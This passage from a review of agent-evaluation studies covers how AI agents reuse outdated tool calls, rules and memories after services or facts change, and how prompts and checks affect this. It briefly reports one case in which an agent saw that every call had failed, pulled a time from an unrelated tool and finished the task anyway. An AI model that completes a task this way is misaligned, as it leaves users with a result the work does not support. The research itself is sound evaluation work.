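The agents nearly always remembered the right people but made mistakes with the interface. Notes did less harm than a full conversation, though the experiment did not test why. This may be partly because between a quarter and two-fifths of the notes files left out the old field or value, so the agent could not copy it. Agents with notes also searched the documentation more often.

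Repetition made the problem worse. Success with out-of-date experience dropped from 46 percent after one earlier task to 33 percent after three and 26 percent after ten. Luchins, by contrast, had reported that practice problems after the first made no difference to people. Ten similar calls in the conversation are probably a stronger pattern for the agents to imitate than one, although Xu and colleagues say they have not established the cause. The agents were not forming a habit as a rat does, because nothing in the models' networks changes between tasks.

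### Telling agents to check

The most obvious remedy is to tell the agent that the service has changed. Xu and colleagues tried this and several other additions, always with out-of-date experience in the conversation.

| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | Not tested |
| Standing instruction to read the documentation first | 29% | Not tested |
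| The same instruction beside the request | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

The update notice gave a date and referred the agent to the documentation, but hardly any agents checked it. The standing instruction to check the documentation did harm. Agents followed it in 98 percent of earlier tasks but only 4 percent of final ones. By the final task they had just read the old documentation, which may have made them more confident in the old call.

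Placing the same instruction beside the request made every agent search. This almost eliminated failures when the documentation contained the answer, but had almost no effect when the answer was missing. A manager who tested the instruction only on well-documented tools would wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

Searching the documentation adds about 0.6 model calls per task when nothing has changed. After a change, it prevents a failure in roughly 53 of every 100 tasks. Under the checking condition, if one task in a hundred follows a change, the search is worthwhile when a failed task costs more than about 120 model calls (0.63 / 0.53 / 0.01). A failure that leaves a meeting with no participants could easily cost a company more than that.

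Reading back the result is the better choice for poorly documented tools, but it took 6.5 model calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation, compared with about three for an agent with valid experience. Everyday use would probably take fewer calls, because in these runs the tool had changed and most agents also had to find and correct an error. Xu and colleagues did not measure how many model calls the instruction adds when the old tool call still works.

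A service can instead return the stored record after every change, so the agent sees it without asking. This raised the success rate from 45 to 79 percent, at 4.6 calls per task. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record showing the wrong result and did not try again.

### Histories that researchers write

Many studies of agent memory give the agent an earlier conversation that the researchers wrote. Xu and colleagues found that this can hide most of the failures that out-of-date experience causes. When the conversation they wrote ended with a check of the stored result, agents copied the check along with the tool call, and 88 percent of runs with out-of-date experience succeeded. Only 46 percent succeeded when the experience came from the agents' own earlier tasks.

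Without the check, agents given the invented history still did somewhat better than those with real experience, at 58 percent. The difference has no clear explanation, but it is another reason to let agents do the earlier task themselves.

The results may not apply to agents in real use, because the services were artificial, each version differed in a single detail, and the tasks were short. Real updates often change several things at once and may produce an error that alerts the agent. All six models also ran in the same simple loop, while commercial agents may have their own planning or checking steps. The researchers did not preregister the runs with incomplete documentation, though they did preregister most of the others.

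### When the old tool visibly fails

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested whether agents adapt when a tool they have been using starts returning errors. The design was based on card-sorting tasks. An agent had to schedule meetings using three groups of tools that did the same job under different names. Only one group worked at a time, and calls to the others returned a failure that the agent could see. The working group changed without warning after turns 15, 40 and 65 of a 90-turn session.

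At the two later change points, Ye copied the session and continued it in three ways: an earlier group worked again, a group that had not worked before started working, or nothing changed. The copies had the same history, so differences between them came mainly from what happened after the copying.

Ye's main score, called set-shifting accuracy, starts with the share of the agent's calls that went to the working group after each change. It then multiplies these shares:

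Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

s₁ is the share after the first change, and K is the number of changes. Suppose an agent calls one tool from the working group and one from another group on every turn. Its share is always 0.5, so its score after three changes is 0.125, even though it found a working tool after every change. An agent that adapts perfectly twice and then misses the third change completely scores zero. A low score can therefore result from either caution or failure to adapt.

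GPT-5.5 was mostly cautious. When the group that had never worked before started working, GPT-5.5 sent only 25 percent of its calls to that group and scored 0.14. It still completed 87 percent of the tasks because it usually called the working group along with others. Extra calls to look up free times do little harm, but calling several groups would be a bad way to send emails.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro more often picked one group and stayed with it. In one run, it was still calling the first group on turn 41, 25 turns after that group had stopped working. It noted "All failed", took a meeting time from a time-zone tool, drafted the email and finished without ever trying another group. Visible errors are not enough to make an agent switch groups if it can find some other way to produce an answer.

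Ye reran one sequence with a more informative error message, which said that the tool was temporarily unavailable, and the scores of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely changed. That test had only four or five runs per model, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

The agents received an extra instruction to reuse the tool that had just worked, switch groups as soon as it failed, and avoid mixing groups.

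| Model | Score without the instruction | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Part of GPT-5.5's gain is less impressive than it looks, because the instruction forbade the mixing that had lowered its score. But the instruction also prevented real failures. Without the instruction, when a new group became the working one, GPT-5.5 left it out on 18 percent of turns and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 36 percent. Both rates fell to zero with the instruction, while MiMo-V2.5's rose from 34 to 44 percent.

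Ye suggests that more capable models respond better to such prompts, but four models are too few to establish this. A small additional test of Claude Opus 4.8 is consistent with the idea that stronger models keep using the working tool. In six runs without the instruction, Opus 4.8 completed 99 percent of the tasks after a change to a new group, again by calling several groups.

The wording of tool descriptions also mattered. In tests with five groups of cloud storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five groups when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, and about one when the descriptions presented them as competing providers. Some apparent caution or rigidity may therefore be a response to the wording of the descriptions.

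### Rules that the agent has to discover

In both experiments so far, the new rule was simple once the agent looked. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) required agents to work out a hidden rule. In invented settings such as finance and cybersecurity, an agent used several measurements of each case to choose among four actions, ranging from mildest to strongest. It could also make up test cases and see how well each action would do. Partway through, without notice, one of the measurements that mattered stopped mattering, another took its place, and a third reversed its effect.

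The score is zero for random choice and 100 for always choosing the best action. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest of eight models with 67, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 62. Six models did clearly better than chance before the change. Their scores fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch of cases after the change and were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level in the last two batches.

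Even an ideal learner would lose points in the first batch, because it would have no reason to expect a change. The incomplete recovery is better evidence of a problem, but an agent may have dropped the old rule without finding the new one. The agents' own descriptions of the rule help to distinguish this from keeping the old rule. Agents described the rule identically before and after the change in 36.3 percent of eligible episodes, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 65.6 percent of its own.

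Agents found the reversal harder to recognise than the replacement. In 17.7 percent of episodes, they identified both the measurement that had dropped out and the one that had replaced it but missed the reversal. In 4.1 percent, they recognised the reversal but missed the replacement. Reversals may be harder to notice because the old cue still matters. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because an agent gets credit for recognising a reversal only if it knew the direction of the effect both before and after the change.

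Wang and colleagues also forced agents to make more test cases. The average number rose from 34 to 54, but scores fell by two points. Agents that repeated old test cases after the change tended to recognise it better, especially Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol. This is only a correlation, but repeating a case plausibly helps because a different best action for the same case shows that the rule has changed. A new case can be hard to interpret when the agent is unsure of the rule.

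Leaving earlier cases and choices in view improved the average score by 9.4 points. Only Qwen3.8-27B did worse, and it also made far fewer test cases. Wang and colleagues think it may have trusted old evidence without checking it. This resembles the "attendees" failure, except that the agent had a record of examples instead of a working call.

### False notes and outdated memories

Notes can preserve a mistake even if nothing changes. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 copies of a Claude Opus 4.7 agent on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no assigned goal. Every hour the agents' conversation and the island reset, but their notes remained. The researchers then gave these agents tasks and compared them with new agents.

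Experience usually helped. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the new ones. But two experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, shorter than any new agent's. The notes of one weak builder contained the false claim that placing blocks by hand was unreliable and that throwing them was better. When Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this claim and ran the agent again, its towers were significantly taller.

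The experiment provides unusually direct evidence that a single written belief can control later behaviour, because the edited copy differed from the original only in those notes. It does not show a rule outliving its reason, since the island's physics never changed.

Accurate notes could also make an agent perform worse. One agent had discovered that it could throw a block much higher while jumping. Without its notes on this technique, it took 19 minutes instead of one to throw a block onto the highest point, but it did better at getting many objects there, apparently because it went back to carrying them. This looks like the Einstellung effect, in which a method that works well for one task keeps someone from using a better method for another. Cloos and colleagues edited the notes of only three agents, which they selected, so the results don't show how often notes do harm.

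Agents can also correct such notes by retrying the action. Another agent had recorded that it could not put down a certain rock, but it later succeeded from a greater height and used the rock to help it climb.

The facts a personal assistant stores about a user can change without the user saying so. For example, a woman whose assistant has noted that she cycles to work might later mention that she has broken her leg, but not that she has stopped cycling. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios like this, with 1,200 questions that test whether a model recognises that the old fact is out of date, rejects a request that assumes the old fact, and uses the new fact when giving advice.

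*STALE* reports that the best model answered 55.2 percent of questions correctly overall. Models often accepted an outdated assumption in the user's question, and even when they recognised that a memory was outdated, they did not always act on the new information. Asking about each step separately reveals this failure, which a card-sorting score cannot do.

*PACMI* (2026) points out that an outdated memory may still be highly relevant to a question, so searching for the most relevant entry does not solve this problem. A search for how the woman travels to work would find the note about cycling. The paper's proposed system records which memories depend on which others, so that a change to one prompts a review of those that depend on it. It also keeps old facts as history, because the woman may later ask how she used to travel. Chao and colleagues found that updating memories when new information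 arrives substantially improved results.

### Choosing what to check

An agent with hundreds of stored notes cannot check them all. Kazuki Nakayashiki's *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) gave agents six memories from earlier work. One memory restricted the decision they had to make, but a later record had withdrawn that restriction. The agents could open the records behind only some of the memories.

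Xu and colleagues report that the agents rarely opened the record that mattered when they had two checks, but opened it in 88.7 percent of cases when they had four. Choosing at random, they would have found it a third of the time with two checks and two-thirds of the time with four. The agents were therefore willing to check the restriction, but gave it a low priority.

Nakayashiki had found earlier that agents mostly check memories that support their existing plan. They also checked a memory much less often when it contained a restriction than when the restriction was missing. Similarly, the chess players' eyes kept returning to the squares of their first solution. An agent that takes a restriction for granted makes a plan that obeys it, then checks the details of that plan.

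According to the paper's abstract, agents returned to correct decisions when given better rules for choosing which record to open. A follow-up, *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026), examined how to word such a rule when the agent can make only one check. On six models, describing the kind of record to look for worked 35 percentage points better than giving its identification number. The advantage did not meet the study's own standard on a second panel of nine models. On three Claude models, adding the number to the description removed the benefit. As with the instruction to read the documentation, remedies that sound equivalent may have very different effects.

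### Where the results agree

Across these experiments, agents often reused what they had stored without testing it, even when a test would have taken little effort. Specific checks close to the decision were also more reliable than general encouragement to be careful.

The experiments seem to conflict on whether making an agent check more is useful. Reading back the calendar fixed most errors, while forcing agents to make more test cases did not help in *AdaExploreBench*. This is probably because reading back the calendar reveals more. A stored meeting with no participants shows directly what went wrong. A test case shows only how one set of measurements affects the result, so the agent has to choose a useful case and then reason from it.

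There is little evidence on the strongest models. Xu and colleagues tested six models, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and one of the six avoided nearly all the failures by reading back every result. Ye tested GPT-5.5 and, briefly, Claude Opus 4.8. Wang and colleagues included GPT-6 Sol but no Claude model. None of the three studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

Those two models rejected every impossible problem in Yang and Wang's engineering test, so they may also be more likely to notice "guests" in a tool definition. But that test included all the relevant facts in the question. When documentation is incomplete, a model has to look up the result of a call that the service has just accepted, and success on the engineering problems is little evidence that the model would do this.
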